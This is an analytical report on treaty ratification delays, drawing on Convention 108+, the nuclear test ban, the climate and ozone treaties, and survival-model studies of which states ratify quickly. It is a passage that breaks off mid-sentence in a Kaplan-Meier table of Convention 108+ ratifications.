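Convention 108+, the 2018 protocol that updates the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, shows how a high ratification threshold can delay a treaty with broad support. At first, every party to the original convention, which now has 55, had to ratify it. If that had not happened within five years of the protocol's opening for signature, 38 ratifications would be enough.

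The protocol opened for signature on 10 October 2018. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* gives the date of each ratification, so the treaty's progress can be compared with the curve.

| Ratification | Predicted by the curve | Actual time from opening |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 10th | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 20th | 2.3 years | 4.0 years |
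| 30th | 3.7 years | 5.0 years |
| 34th | 4.6 years | 7.6 years |
| 38th | 5.9 years | Not reached by July 2026 (7.8 years) |

The curve's dates were too early throughout, partly because only 21 of the 46 signatories signed on the first day, and the last did not sign until June 2023. But a low entry condition would still have brought the protocol into force sooner than a high one. Poland was the fifth to ratify, on 10 June 2020. With a condition of five ratifications and the Council's usual three-month wait, the protocol would have entered into force on 1 October 2020, just under two years after it opened for signature.

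Convention 108+ was still not in force when Moldova ratified it on 15 May 2026. Moldova was the 34th state to ratify, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The convention needed four more ratifications to enter into force.

Coming close to the target did not speed up ratification. Eleven states ratified in 2023, when the requirement fell to 38, bringing the total to 31. Only three followed in the next two and a half years. At that rate the 38th ratification would come in late 2029, though it could come much sooner if a few governments finished at about the same time. Twelve signatories had not ratified by July 2026, including Russia, whose signature has been suspended since March 2022. Another nine parties to the original convention had not signed the protocol.

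The drafters set a strict condition because the protocol changes an existing treaty, and if only a few parties accept the changes, some will follow the new rules while others follow the old ones. Thirty-eight ratifications will not remove this problem, because the updated convention will apply only to the states that have ratified it. The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the First Round of Evaluation under Convention 108+* calls this "partial" entry into force.

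The delay holds up compliance reviews. The updated convention gives a committee the power to review whether parties comply and to recommend changes where they do not. The methodology sets out a first review of the 38 ratifying states, but that review cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, Lithuania and Norway have declared that they will apply the protocol provisionally, before it enters into force. Norway made its declaration when it signed in 2018 and had still not ratified by July 2026. Provisional application can therefore reduce the harm from a high entry condition, but only five of the 46 signatories chose it.

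### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the Partial Test Ban allows. It enters into force 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it. It opened for signature on 24 September 1996 and had still not entered into force more than 30 years later.

The negotiators knew this might happen. Talks began in 1994, and according to Diallo, the entry condition became their most disputed issue. Britain, France, Russia and China insisted on ratification by all five recognised nuclear powers and by India, Israel and Pakistan, which already had nuclear weapons or were thought capable of building them. Russia's negotiator, Grigory Berdennikov, argued that a treaty in force without the key states "may become a caricature of itself". Japan and Australia wanted to require only a set number of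 ratifications, because naming states would give each of them a veto. They were especially worried about India, which was still debating whether to develop its nuclear forces.

The United States proposed a compromise under which the five nuclear powers would have to ratify, and the states that had joined could then meet to waive the remaining requirements. The other four nuclear powers rejected the waiver. Britain suggested requiring ratification by the members of the Conference on Disarmament, the body where the talks took place, but a dispute over admitting new members blocked that plan.

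In June 1996 the chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker, proposed the list of 44. It consisted of countries that took part in the Conference and had nuclear power or research reactors, so it included all eight states in the dispute without singling them out as nuclear threats. India rejected the text, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it that September.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 specified states have ratified it. The United States Senate voted against ratification in October 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, so nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing.

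| Position in November 2023 | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but not ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Signed, ratified and then revoked ratification | Russia |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

Even if all 44 states had been willing to ratify, the wait would probably have been long, since the last of 44 ratifications comes after about 17 years on the lognormal curve. Requiring unanimity can also make failure likely even when each state will probably ratify. If each state had an independent 95 per cent chance of eventually ratifying, the chance that all 44 would do so is only about 10 per cent.

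*How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) shows why such a condition may also discourage the states that are undecided. In its model, a state gains *b* if every party goes along with an agreement and can secure a smaller gain, *s*, by blocking it. If the state thinks that each of the other parties will go along with probability *q*, it should go along only if

$$b\,q^{N-1} \ge s$$

If each state values an agreement twice as much as blocking it, a state in a two-party agreement needs to be only 50 per cent confident that the other will join, while a state in a 44-party agreement needs to be more than 98 per cent confident in each of the other 43. When every state must join, doubt about a single one can weaken the case for all the rest, even though a high entry condition is supposed to assure each state that the others will join.

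The model treats each state's decision as independent, which was not true of the test ban. Diallo reports that India and Pakistan each said it would ratify once the other had, and that other holdouts were waiting for the United States. Such links can keep several states out together. One ratification could also lead to several more, but so far none of the missing states has gone first.

If the test ban treaty is not in force after three years, the states that have ratified it can call conferences to look for ways to speed up ratification, but these conferences cannot waive the entry condition. The treaty therefore has no fallback like the one in Convention 108+, where a smaller number of states became enough after five years.

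A treaty that requires ratification by named states can still enter into force quickly, as the Partial Test Ban Treaty did, but that treaty required ratification only by the three states that had written it.

### Double conditions: Kyoto, Paris and Montreal

A double condition requires a set number of ratifications and a minimum share of whatever the treaty regulates. It ensures that large countries take part but doesn't name them, so in principle no single country has a veto. The two main climate treaties used nearly the same formula, with very different results.

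| | Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 16 March 1998 | 22 April 2016 |
| Ratifications needed | 55 | 55 |
| Emissions share needed | 55% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions |
| Number reached | 23 May 2002 | 21 September 2016 |
| Share reached | 18 November 2004 | 5 October 2016 |
| In force | 16 February 2005 | 4 November 2016 |
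| Time taken | 6.9 years | 0.5 years |

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, limited the emissions of industrialised countries. To enter into force, it needed 55 ratifications, and the ratifying countries had to account for a minimum share of industrialised countries' emissions. If the only condition had been 55 ratifications, it would have entered into force in August 2002, after its 90-day wait. The emissions requirement delayed it by another two and a half years.

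The Kyoto Protocol could not take effect until the countries ratifying it included industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, which accounted for about 36 per cent, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. The remaining countries had 64 per cent between them, but Russia had about 17 per cent, so they could not reach 55 without it. The American decision therefore gave Russia a veto in practice, though the treaty did not provide for one. Russia's ratification in November 2004 met the condition.

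The condition also gave other countries bargaining power. Japan and Canada together had about 12 per cent, enough to keep the treaty out of force if both refused. Barrett writes that after the American withdrawal they insisted on generous credit for the carbon absorbed by their forests and land in return for ratifying. These credits brought in more countries but weakened the treaty. He also notes that Russia had already received a limit far above its emissions. In 2005 Russia's emissions were almost 29 per cent below their 1990 level, while its limit required no reduction from that level.

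Ratification did not guarantee compliance either. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by 2005 they were 25 per cent above it. Barrett concludes that making Kyoto's obligations depend on other countries' ratifications did little to change anyone's behaviour.

The Paris Agreement met a similar condition in less than six months. Its 55 per cent threshold counted emissions from the whole world, so many more combinations of countries could reach it. China and the United States, the two largest emitters, accounted for about 38 per cent. The other countries could have met the condition without either of them, but both ratified on 3 September 2016. Another 31 countries ratified on 21 September at an event during the UN General Assembly, and the EU's ratification on 5 October helped bring the total above 55 per cent.

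The Paris Agreement probably took effect quickly less because of the easier arithmetic than because each country chooses its own target, which made ratifying much less demanding than accepting a negotiated limit. The approaching American election may also have encouraged governments to finish quickly. Because countries choose their own targets, the entry condition could assure governments that others would join, but not that they would make large cuts. Barrett told Inside Climate News (*Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*) that countries want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute", which in his view the agreement does not provide.

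The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances is a better example of a strict entry condition that worked. Its first parties had to represent two-thirds of world consumption of those substances, yet it entered into force in 1.3 years. Unlike the Paris Agreement, it also required real cuts.

Barrett attributes much of the treaty's success to the incentives it gave countries to join. It banned trade in the controlled chemicals between parties and outsiders, so a country that stayed out risked losing both suppliers and customers. As of 2008, Barrett writes, this threat had been enough that the parties had never needed to impose the trade restrictions. From 1990, rich countries also paid developing countries' costs of complying. The problem was easier to solve than climate change, since substitutes for the chemicals were fairly cheap and the companies that made the old products were well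 placed to sell the new ones.

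## Statistical studies of which states ratify quickly

The curve for environmental treaties doesn't distinguish between signatories, but some governments regularly ratify faster than others. Researchers have compared thousands of ratifications to find which features of countries and treaties predict speed. Legislative hurdles have one of the clearest effects. Most other features seem to change the expected wait by months rather than years.

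### How a survival model works

A survival model estimates a "hazard", the chance that a state ratifies in a given period if it has not yet done so. Like the year-by-year calculation for treaties, it includes unfinished cases, which here are states that have not ratified.

To see which features matter, researchers often use a version called the Cox model. Each time a state ratifies, the model compares it with all the states still waiting at that moment. If those that ratify tend to be richer than those still waiting, the model links wealth to a higher hazard. In symbols,

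$$h(t)=h_0(t)\,e^{b_1x_1+b_2x_2+\dots}$$

Here *h*₀ is the baseline hazard at time *t*, each *x* is a feature of the state, and each *b* is the estimated weight of the corresponding feature. A feature's hazard ratio is *e* raised to the power *b*. The hazard is multiplied by this ratio when the feature rises by one unit and the other measured features stay the same.

The table shows how different hazard ratios change the chance of ratifying in a given year for a state that would otherwise have a 20 per cent chance, and how they change the median wait on the curve for environmental treaties. A hazard ratio of 1.5 does not mean that a state ratifies in two-thirds of the time it would otherwise take.

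| Hazard ratio | Chance of ratifying that year | Median wait after signature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 13% | 4.0 years |
| 0.8 | 16% | 3.2 years |
| 1 | 20% | 2.7 years |
| 1.25 | 24% | 2.3 years |
| 1.5 | 28% | 2.0 years |
| 2 | 36% | 1.7 years |

The size of a ratio also depends on the unit of measurement. In the doctoral thesis *Essays on International Environmental Agreements*, Nazarova (2022) estimated a ratio of only 1.007 for each additional $1,000 of income per person, but a country that is $30,000 richer per person has a hazard about 23 per cent higher.

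The basic Cox model assumes that a hazard ratio stays the same however long states have waited, which is often untrue. Nazarova found that signing a treaty raised the hazard of ratification by 49 per cent on average. When she let the effect change over time, the ratio started at 3.7 and fell to 1, meaning no effect, after about eight years.

### What the main studies compared

Haftel and Thompson's *Delayed Ratification* (2011) covers 2,595 bilateral investment treaties from 1959 to 2007, involving 176 states. In these treaties, two countries promise to protect each other's investors. About half of such treaties enter into force within two years of signature, and 2,030 of those in the sample had entered into force by 2007.

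Haftel and Thompson could find only the date each treaty took effect, not when each country ratified it. They therefore assumed that the country facing the greater obstacles to ratification determined how long the treaty took to enter into force. They measured each country's features only in the year of signature, so their model does not account for later elections and crises.

The paper's summary of its results seems to understate most of them. Military allies had a hazard ratio of 1.23, or a 23 per cent higher hazard, but the summary gives the increase as 11 per cent. The summary's figures appear to come from dividing a change in the logarithm of the hazard by a baseline value, which does not give the percentage change in the hazard. The percentages below come directly from the hazard ratios. Some may describe only the start of the wait, because the model lets certain effects change over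 time.

Nazarova studied 52 environmental treaties and 203 countries between 1975 and 2017. Her main model covers 2,372 country-treaty pairs, of which 2,059 ended in ratification. She gave each treaty its own baseline hazard, so the model compares countries that faced the same text. It controls for income, democracy, trade and the time until the next election, but not for the number of legislative chambers that must approve a treaty.

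*Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (Korula 1992) examined 61 environmental treaties from 1972 to 1992, using a sample of 30 European states and the European Community. On average, a treaty took 4.2 years after adoption to bind a country that joined it. Korula only compared averages and calculated simple correlations, which do not separate the effect of wealth, for example, from the effects of other features common in wealthy countries. The averages are also too low because they leave out countries that had not ratified.

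*Regional patterns of multilateral treaty cooperation* (Schulz and Levick, 2023) has the widest sample, covering 179 states and 245 treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General between 1945 and 2018. Schulz and Levick used a survival model to test whether Latin American governments deserve their reputation for signing treaties and then failing to ratify them. For these global treaties, they found no difference between Latin America and the combined group of North America and Europe.

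These studies cover investment treaties, environmental treaties and UN treaties of all kinds. Their estimates may not apply to treaties on cybercrime, data protection or AI, which involve different laws and interest groups.

### Legislatures and veto players

Haftel and Thompson scored each country from zero, where the government needs no legislative approval to ratify a treaty, to three, where it needs a supermajority. If neither country needs approval, their model predicts that almost all investment treaties will be in force within five years. If one of them needs a majority in each of two chambers, it predicts that only about half will be.

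Each step up the scale lowered the hazard in all five versions of the model, by 19 per cent in one and by 58 to 71 per cent in the other four. The larger figures may apply only at first.

Coalition partners, courts, regional governments and others can also block a treaty or the laws needed to carry it out. Political scientists call them veto players. Each extra point on a World Bank index of checks on the executive lowered the hazard of ratification by 10 to 12 per cent.

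Treaties do not always meet the most resistance where the formal approval rules are strictest. The United States and Russia signed an investment treaty in 1992. The US Senate approved it quickly, despite needing a two-thirds majority. In Russia's parliament, the oil lobby opposed opening the industry to foreign companies, and Russia had still not ratified the treaty almost 20 years later.

The European evidence is less clear. Korula expected the communist states of Eastern Europe to ratify faster, because their parliaments approved whatever the government sent them. Their average was 4.1 years, compared with 4.3 for members of the European Community. Korula suggests that rival interests within the communist bureaucracies caused delays.

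Legislative approval is one of the more plausible causes of delay. A country's constitution usually predates the treaty, so expectations about the treaty cannot have shaped the approval rules. But countries with two-chamber parliaments may differ from others in ways the model does not account for.

The timing of elections had no clear effect in Nazarova's data. She notes that a study using exact election dates found that leaders of developed countries tended to postpone ratification until after an election. Her own data included only the year of each election, which may have hidden such a pattern.

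### Administrative capacity

All three studies that measured wealth found that richer countries or larger economies tended to ratify faster. Haftel and Thompson used the size of the smaller economy as a rough measure of the resources available to its government. Doubling that size raised the hazard of ratification by 6 to 10 per cent. Higher public spending as a share of the economy was also associated with slightly faster ratification.

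In Nazarova's data, the 23 per cent increase for a country $30,000 richer per person would shorten the median wait by about five months. Income made no clear difference among lower-income countries, where a lack of staff should matter most. Korula found a correlation of −0.34 between income per person and time to acceptance. Korula calls this significant, but with 31 cases it is not quite significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

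Capacity may well speed up ratification, since officials must translate the text, consult ministries and draft legislation. But national income is a poor measure of capacity, because rich countries are also more likely to have suitable laws already and to have influenced the treaty's wording. Money also does not remove every obstacle. A former US State Department official told Haftel and Thompson, "We have enormous resources and still have trouble shepherding treaties through."

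### Democracy

Democracy had a small effect in both survival models that included it. The measure runs from −10 for a complete autocracy to 10 for a full democracy. Nazarova found that each point raised the hazard by 1.5 per cent, and Haftel and Thompson's estimates ranged from 0.7 to 2.1 per cent. At 1.5 per cent a point, a full democracy would have a hazard about 35 per cent higher than a complete autocracy.

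In Nazarova's data, the effect was stronger among high-income countries, at 3.6 per cent a point, and absent among lower-income ones. It was also absent for treaties that only certain countries could join, many of them regional.

Other research broadly agrees. In *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*, Karlas (2023) uses a survival analysis of the treaties on certain conventional weapons, mines and cluster munitions, and argues that democracies are more inclined to ratify them. In *Who is in love with multilateralism?*, Elsig, Milewicz and Stürchler (2011) examined 76 treaties from 1990 to 2005 and noted strong participation by Europe's new democracies. Many of those countries were also preparing to join the European Union, so democracy may not have been the main reason they took part.

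Haftel and Thompson think democracies are faster because their politics are more open, which lets a government see which treaties will meet opposition and avoid signing them. If so, democracy mainly improves the choice of treaties to sign. It also tends to bring more veto players, who slow ratification, so its overall effect could be to speed ratification or to slow it. Autocracies can also ratify quickly. The first three states to ratify the UN cybercrime convention, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam, are all authoritarian.

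### The cost and precision of obligations

What a country gives up by joining a disarmament treaty depends partly on its enemies. Onderco and Vignoli (2025), in *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, found that states with active rivals took longer to ratify such treaties between 1976 and 2020. Karlas similarly argues that an insecure environment prevents or delays ratification of treaties on inhumane weapons. He also reports that several studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty linked military disputes to a lower chance of ratification.

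These studies agree, and their finding makes sense because a country that expects to fight has more to lose by giving up a weapon. The withdrawals from the mine ban after Russia's invasion of Ukraine fit this pattern. But states sometimes join even when they have much to lose. Herzog (2025) points out in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* that giving up nuclear weapons has disadvantages for every state, yet most have done so.

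Costs to industry may have a similar effect. Korula describes earlier work by Bertram Spector on 33 environmental agreements, which took nearly six years on average to ratify. Complex agreements took longer. Agreements that combined environmental and business issues probably did too, because companies could organise opposition at home.

Onderco and Vignoli found that states were slower to join disarmament treaties with more binding obligations, but faster to join those that are precisely worded or that delegate more to independent bodies. Precise wording may help because ministries and legislators can see what the treaty would require.

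The finding on delegation seems to conflict with the slower entry into force of the three arms-control treaties that rely on international inspectors. But that comparison covered very few treaties, and entry conditions do not affect a model of individual states' decisions in the same way.

AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, looked instead at the share of signatures on arms-control agreements that had not led to ratification. This share was 28 per cent for the nuclear prohibition treaty, 27 per cent for the Outer Space Treaty and 25 per cent for the Arms Trade Treaty. It had no statistically significant link with the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of compliance and dispute procedures, or whether the agreement was bilateral. Comparing treaties gives far fewer cases than comparing individual states, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

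### Existing domestic law

A state whose laws already meet a treaty's requirements should be able to ratify sooner. Korula cites a League of Nations committee that listed the need for new legislation or spending among the main causes of delay. The committee also listed a lack of parliamentary time, poor preparation of the text, and difficulties that governments noticed only after signing.

Haftel and Thompson, Nazarova and Korula did not measure how closely each country's law matched each treaty, so there is no good estimate of how a close match affects the speed of ratification. One indirect result suggests that it slows ratification. In most versions of Haftel and Thompson's model, investment treaties between countries with a shared colonial heritage, which often have similar legal systems, were ratified at a rate about a third lower than other investment treaties.

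They say this is because such countries need the treaty less. Existing law can therefore make ratification both easier and less worthwhile, as may have happened with the UN convention on electronic communications. For a treaty that requires extensive new legislation, such as the protocol on electronic evidence, the work involved probably matters more.

### Neighbours and major powers

Ratification tends to cluster by region. Karlas argues that states are more likely to ratify weapons treaties if many others in their region have done so. Schulz and Levick found that failure to ratify after signing was more evident in East Asia, Africa and the English-speaking Caribbean than in Latin America. In Korula's data, the five Nordic countries took 3.5 years on average to ratify, and the rest of Europe took 4.3.

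This evidence doesn't prove that countries copy their neighbours. Countries in the same region often have similar laws, enemies and levels of wealth, and they may plan to ratify together, as EU members did with the Arms Trade Treaty. Either could produce the same statistical pattern as imitation.

Trade may also influence how quickly countries ratify. Nazarova measured the number of days between one country's ratification and the next. Countries that sent a larger share of their exports to earlier ratifiers ratified sooner, especially in treaties with restricted membership. She also cites research finding that countries were more likely to ratify the Montreal Protocol once their main trading partners had. A causal link is plausible in that case because the protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined.

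Nazarova also found signs of free riding. When countries already in a treaty made up ten percentage points more of potential members' total economic output, the next ratification took 32 days longer, a large difference given the average gap of 104 days. But a simpler explanation may be that fewer countries are left to ratify, which would lengthen the gaps even without free riding.

Alliances and shared political positions have mixed effects. In Haftel and Thompson's model, military allies had a 23 per cent higher hazard of ratification. The model predicted that pairs of countries that always voted the same way at the UN would ratify their investment treaties within 20 months, while pairs with less similar voting records would take about 40 months. According to Karlas, studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty found that alliances with the United States or the Soviet Union encouraged ratification.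 Onderco and Vignoli found only weak evidence of an alliance effect for disarmament treaties since 1976. Pressure from a superpower may have mattered more during the Cold War, or more for nuclear weapons than for other arms.

### Public attention

Korula found that European countries accepted treaties on the atmosphere in 2.5 years on average, compared with 5.2 years for treaties on rivers and marine pollution. The atmospheric treaties, which included those on the ozone layer, received more media coverage and more attention from campaigners and scientists. But fairly cheap substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals were also available, so publicity may not be the main reason countries accepted the atmospheric treaties faster.

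The opinion surveys are even less conclusive. Countries where more people worried about climate change tended to accept environmental treaties sooner (a correlation of −0.49), but those where more people worried about their local drinking water tended to be slower (0.77). Korula suggests that local concerns compete with international ones for attention.

These figures are based on at most 15 cases. With so few, the climate correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only the drinking water correlation passes. The surveys were also conducted between 1988 and 1990, near the end of the period studied, so they cannot show what the public thought when governments made many of the earlier decisions. Public attention may well speed up ratification, as it seems to have done after Chernobyl, but these data are weak evidence that it does.

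### Does treaty design cause ratification or follow from it?

Governments help write the treaties they later ratify, and they may accept strict or precise terms only when they already expect to ratify. The treaty's design would then be partly a result of expected ratification, not its cause.

Suppose, for example, that adding inspections to a treaty lowers each signatory's chance of ratifying by 20 percentage points. Negotiators add them only to popular treaties, which each signatory would otherwise have an 80 per cent chance of ratifying, and leave them out of treaties with a 60 per cent chance. Signatories then have a 60 per cent chance of ratifying either kind of treaty, and a researcher comparing the two would wrongly conclude that inspections make no difference.

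The lack of a significant result in AMC Insights therefore does not show that negotiators can add verification to any treaty without losing ratifications. Onderco and Vignoli's finding on precision has the same weakness. Governments may agree on exact wording only when they already agree on the substance, and that agreement could be what makes them ratify quickly.

The objection applies less to findings about countries. Investment treaties have very similar terms, and Nazarova compared countries that faced the same treaty, so differences in design cannot explain much of the variation in either study. Some countries may still have found a treaty easier to ratify because they had more influence over its text.

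A related problem is that governments choose what to sign. American officials told Haftel and Thompson that they begin negotiations on an investment treaty only when success looks likely. Research had found that countries with common-law systems, such as Britain and many of its former colonies, were less likely to ratify human rights treaties. But Haftel and Thompson found that these countries ratified investment treaties faster, perhaps because they are more careful about what they sign.

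To check for this, Haftel and Thompson also ran a model that estimated signing and ratification together. The results were largely the same, though the model depends on its own assumptions about how governments choose treaties.

The objection matters more to negotiators than to forecasters. A negotiator who makes a draft more precise only to speed up ratification may gain nothing. If states usually ratify precise treaties sooner, a forecaster can use precision as a clue whatever the reason, provided that governments negotiated the new treaty much as they did the old ones. The clue is less reliable if a few governments write the text and invite the rest to join later.

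### Slow ratification and partial uptake

A survival model gives a low hazard both to states that ratify slowly and to states that never will. The difference matters for the investment treaties, 565 of which had not entered into force by 2007. About 340 of these had already waited more than five years, while at most about 200 others had entered into force after waiting that long. So fewer than four in ten of the treaties that waited more than five years had taken effect by 2007. Some of the rest had merely stalled, but others had little prospect of ratification. Brazil, for instance, signed 14 investment treaties in the 1990s and had ratified none of them.

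The table separates the two outcomes. The entries on uptake also draw on the theory of free riding and the record of arms-control treaties.

| Feature | Evidence that it predicts slow ratification | Evidence that it predicts partial uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by two chambers or a supermajority | Strong for investment treaties | Limited; some treaties stall indefinitely |
| Many veto players | Fairly strong for investment treaties | Limited; individual cases such as Russia |
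| Low administrative capacity | Consistent, but the effect is modest | Little |
| Weak democracy | Small effect that varies between groups | Some, for treaties on inhumane weapons |
| Need for new domestic law | Plausible, with no good estimate | Little |
| Strong obligations | Some, for disarmament treaties | Strong where a few states hold the weapons |
| Vague wording | Some, but perhaps not a cause | Little |
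| Military rivals or insecurity | Consistent for weapons treaties | Fairly strong for weapons treaties |
| Few ratifications in the region | Some, but neighbours share other features | Some, from regional differences |
| Benefits that outsiders also receive | Weak | Strong in theory, mixed in practice |
| Little public attention | Weak | Little |

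## What signatures reveal about later ratification

Signatures are usually the first public evidence of how a new treaty will fare, but they are not equally reliable. The UN Convention against Cybercrime had 96 signatures and only three ratifications in December 2026, whereas most signed investment treaties enter into force. How well a signature predicts ratification depends on why the government signed and how much of the ratification work it had already done.

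### Why governments sign

Some governments sign only when they are almost ready to ratify. Fiji signed a convention on tax cooperation on 15 January 2026 and ratified it 11 days later, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). Fiji had presumably obtained any approval it needed before signing.

Others sign to put pressure on their own legislature. A government can usually sign without a vote, and legislators who then refuse to ratify have to explain themselves to voters and to other countries. Elsig and Milewicz, in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, therefore call signature a type of "pre-commitment". Some lawyers are uneasy about using signature this way. Bradley (2007), in *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution*, notes that many people who want international law to expand also want to restrict executive power. These aims conflict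 because a more binding signature lets the executive commit the country to more without the legislature.

A government may also benefit from signing a treaty it is unlikely to ratify. Elsig and Milewicz give two examples of treaties that the Clinton administration signed but the United States never ratified. The administration signed the Kyoto Protocol partly to show supporters that it represented their interests, and it signed the Rome Statute to have a say in how the International Criminal Court developed.

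Many signatures also depend on the diplomatic calendar. The Council of Europe reported that Andorra, Monaco and San Marino signed conventions on match-fixing and on safety at football matches when sports ministers met in Monaco on 3 November 2026. Both treaties had been open for at least eight years, so the meeting probably explains why they signed then. On 15 May 2026, twelve states and the EU signed or ratified ten treaties, according to the Council of Europe.

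A crisis can have the same effect on a larger scale. In the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the number of signatories to a 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism rose from 42 to 131. Elsig and Milewicz report that many of those countries then took a long time to ratify it. They think diplomats at the UN in New York were keener on the convention than their colleagues at home.

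### The influence of negotiators

Elsig and Milewicz tested a more general version of this idea, that diplomats who help write a treaty become attached to it. A diplomat who has drafted a clause has a personal and professional interest in the treaty's success. Diplomats also trade concessions, and refusing to sign afterwards would look like breaking a bargain. In the talks on the Cartagena Protocol, which covers genetically modified organisms, Brazil's deputy negotiator was happy to find that one article repeated his instructions almost word for word, even though his delegation had hesitated to propose them.

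These diplomats advise their governments to sign, but they have much less influence over ratification, when parliaments, opposition parties and interest groups become involved. If the theory is right, countries with larger delegations should be quicker to sign but no quicker to ratify.

Elsig and Milewicz fitted a Cox model to 52 global treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005, with data on signatures and ratifications up to 2008. They measured participation by the size of each country's mission to the UN. For 13 prominent treaties, they also recorded the size of each country's delegation to the talks. The ranges below come from versions of the model with different controls.

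| One more diplomat | Change in the rate of signing | Change in the rate of ratifying |
|---|---|---|
| In the country's UN mission | +0.8% to +1.9% | −0.1% to +0.5% |
| In its delegation to the talks | +1.5% to +5.3% | −0.3% to +2.2% |

The number of diplomats a country had at the UN was linked with ratification only in the simplest version of each model. Once the models included wealth, democracy and legal tradition, only the link with signing remained. The effect on signing is moderate for most countries. A country with 19 diplomats at the UN signed at a rate 14 to 37 per cent higher than one with two.

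If governments sent large delegations simply because they cared more about the subject, they should also have ratified sooner, and they did not. A more serious limitation is that the ratification model covers all countries, including those that never signed, so it doesn't directly measure how often countries with large delegations ratified the treaties they signed.

Only Spain, Denmark and Norway were among the leaders in both signatures and ratifications. Finland signed the most of the 52 treaties, with 42, followed by Denmark with 41 and Sweden and Germany with 39 each. Spain ratified the most, with 39, followed by Romania and Slovenia with 37 each and Latvia and Lithuania with 36 each. Spain had signed only 38, so it must have joined at least one treaty without signing it.

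Early signatures also exaggerated the differences in ratification between some subjects. Countries signed security and crime treaties at more than twice the rate of environmental treaties, but ratified them at a rate only about 45 per cent higher.

In the paper, a general index of domestic political constraints had no clear effect on either signing or ratifying. That is hard to reconcile with Haftel and Thompson's finding that legislative hurdles and veto players considerably delayed the ratification of investment treaties. Their more specific measure of legislative hurdles may account for some of the difference.

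### How one country's signature affects others

A signature may also influence ratification in other countries. Legislators often cannot judge for themselves how serious a distant environmental problem is. If countries with scientific expertise sign a treaty, sceptical legislators elsewhere may conclude that the problem deserves their attention.

*Signaling by Signature* (Hugh-Jones, Milewicz and Ward, 2016) models this argument as a mathematical game and tests it on 126 environmental agreements. The agreements were more likely to be ratified when their signatories included countries with a high level of knowledge, either in general or about the issue.

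The signatures may not have persuaded other governments to ratify. Well-informed governments may be better at recognising treaties that others will ratify anyway, or they may have helped to write treaties that suited many countries. Either way, their signatures suggest that others will ratify, so a forecaster should look at which countries have signed as well as how many.

### Investment treaties

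Signatures have been a much more reliable guide to later ratification for treaties between two countries. *The Entry into Force of Bilateral Investment Treaties (BITs)* (2006), by the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, covers 2,495 treaties signed from 1959 to 2005. By the end of 2005, 1,891 of them, or 75.8 per cent, were in force. The share was higher for older treaties and reached about 90 per cent after ten years.

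| Year signed | Treaties signed | In force at the end of 2005 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 64 | 60 | 94% |
| 1996 | 211 | 192 | 91% |
| 1998 | 177 | 129 | 73% |
| 2000 | 131 | 77 | 59% |
| 2002 | 127 | 74 | 58% |
| 2004 | 79 | 26 | 33% |
| 2005 | 70 | 6 | 9% |

Both governments must ratify an investment treaty before it takes effect, so the share of signatures that led to ratification is higher than the share of treaties in force. If the two governments' decisions were independent and 90 per cent of treaties were in force, about 95 per cent of signatures would have led to ratification. In Mazzega's environmental data, about 86 per cent did.

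The 90 per cent figure comes from treaties signed by the mid-1990s, and later treaties were not clearly on course to match it. The later treaties had had less time to enter into force, but that does not fully explain the decline in the table. Of all the treaties that had entered into force, 94 per cent had done so within five years of signature. If the treaties signed in 2000 had followed the older pattern, about 86 per cent would have been in force by the end of 2005, but only 59 per cent were.

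Some of the decline may come from missing information. UNCTAD relied on governments to report their treaties' status, and their average response rate ranged from 17 per cent in Africa to 61 per cent in Europe. It could not establish the exact status of 369 treaties. If all were in force, the overall share of treaties in force would be 91 per cent instead of 76.

Even the lower figure may be too high for a treaty open to many countries. Two governments that negotiate an investment treaty have chosen each other as partners, but a government that signs a global treaty may have had little part in writing it.

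### The 46 signatories of Convention 108+

Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's data protection update, is still not in force, but enough time has passed to see how many of its signatories went on to ratify it. The Dutch Treaty Database gives the dates for all 46 signatories up to July 2026, when 34 had ratified. The Council of Europe listed no further ratifications in September, October or early November, though its September list is incomplete.

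The 34 states that ratified had a median lag of 2.6 years. If the 12 signatories that had not ratified are included and counted as slower than all the others, the median rises to about 3.6 years.

#### The Kaplan-Meier steps

Placing every unfinished case last is a shortcut that slightly misrepresents Cabo Verde's wait, since it signed only in June 2023 and had waited about three years when the record ended. The standard way to handle such cases is the Kaplan-Meier method, which works like the year-by-year calculation for treaties but takes a step at each ratification instead of each year. If *n* states are waiting just before one of them ratifies, the method multiplies the share still waiting by (*n* − 1)/*n*.

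The table shows the steps around the median.

| Event | Years since signature | States waiting just before | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia and Herzegovina ratifies | 3.0 | 27 | 56.5% |
| Cabo Verde's record ends | Just over 3.0 | 26 | 56.5% |
| Moldova ratifies | 3.3 | 25 | 54.3% |
| Slovakia ratifies | 3.5 | 24 | 52.0% |
| Argentina ratifies | 3.6 | 23 | 49.7% |

The last four rows amount to

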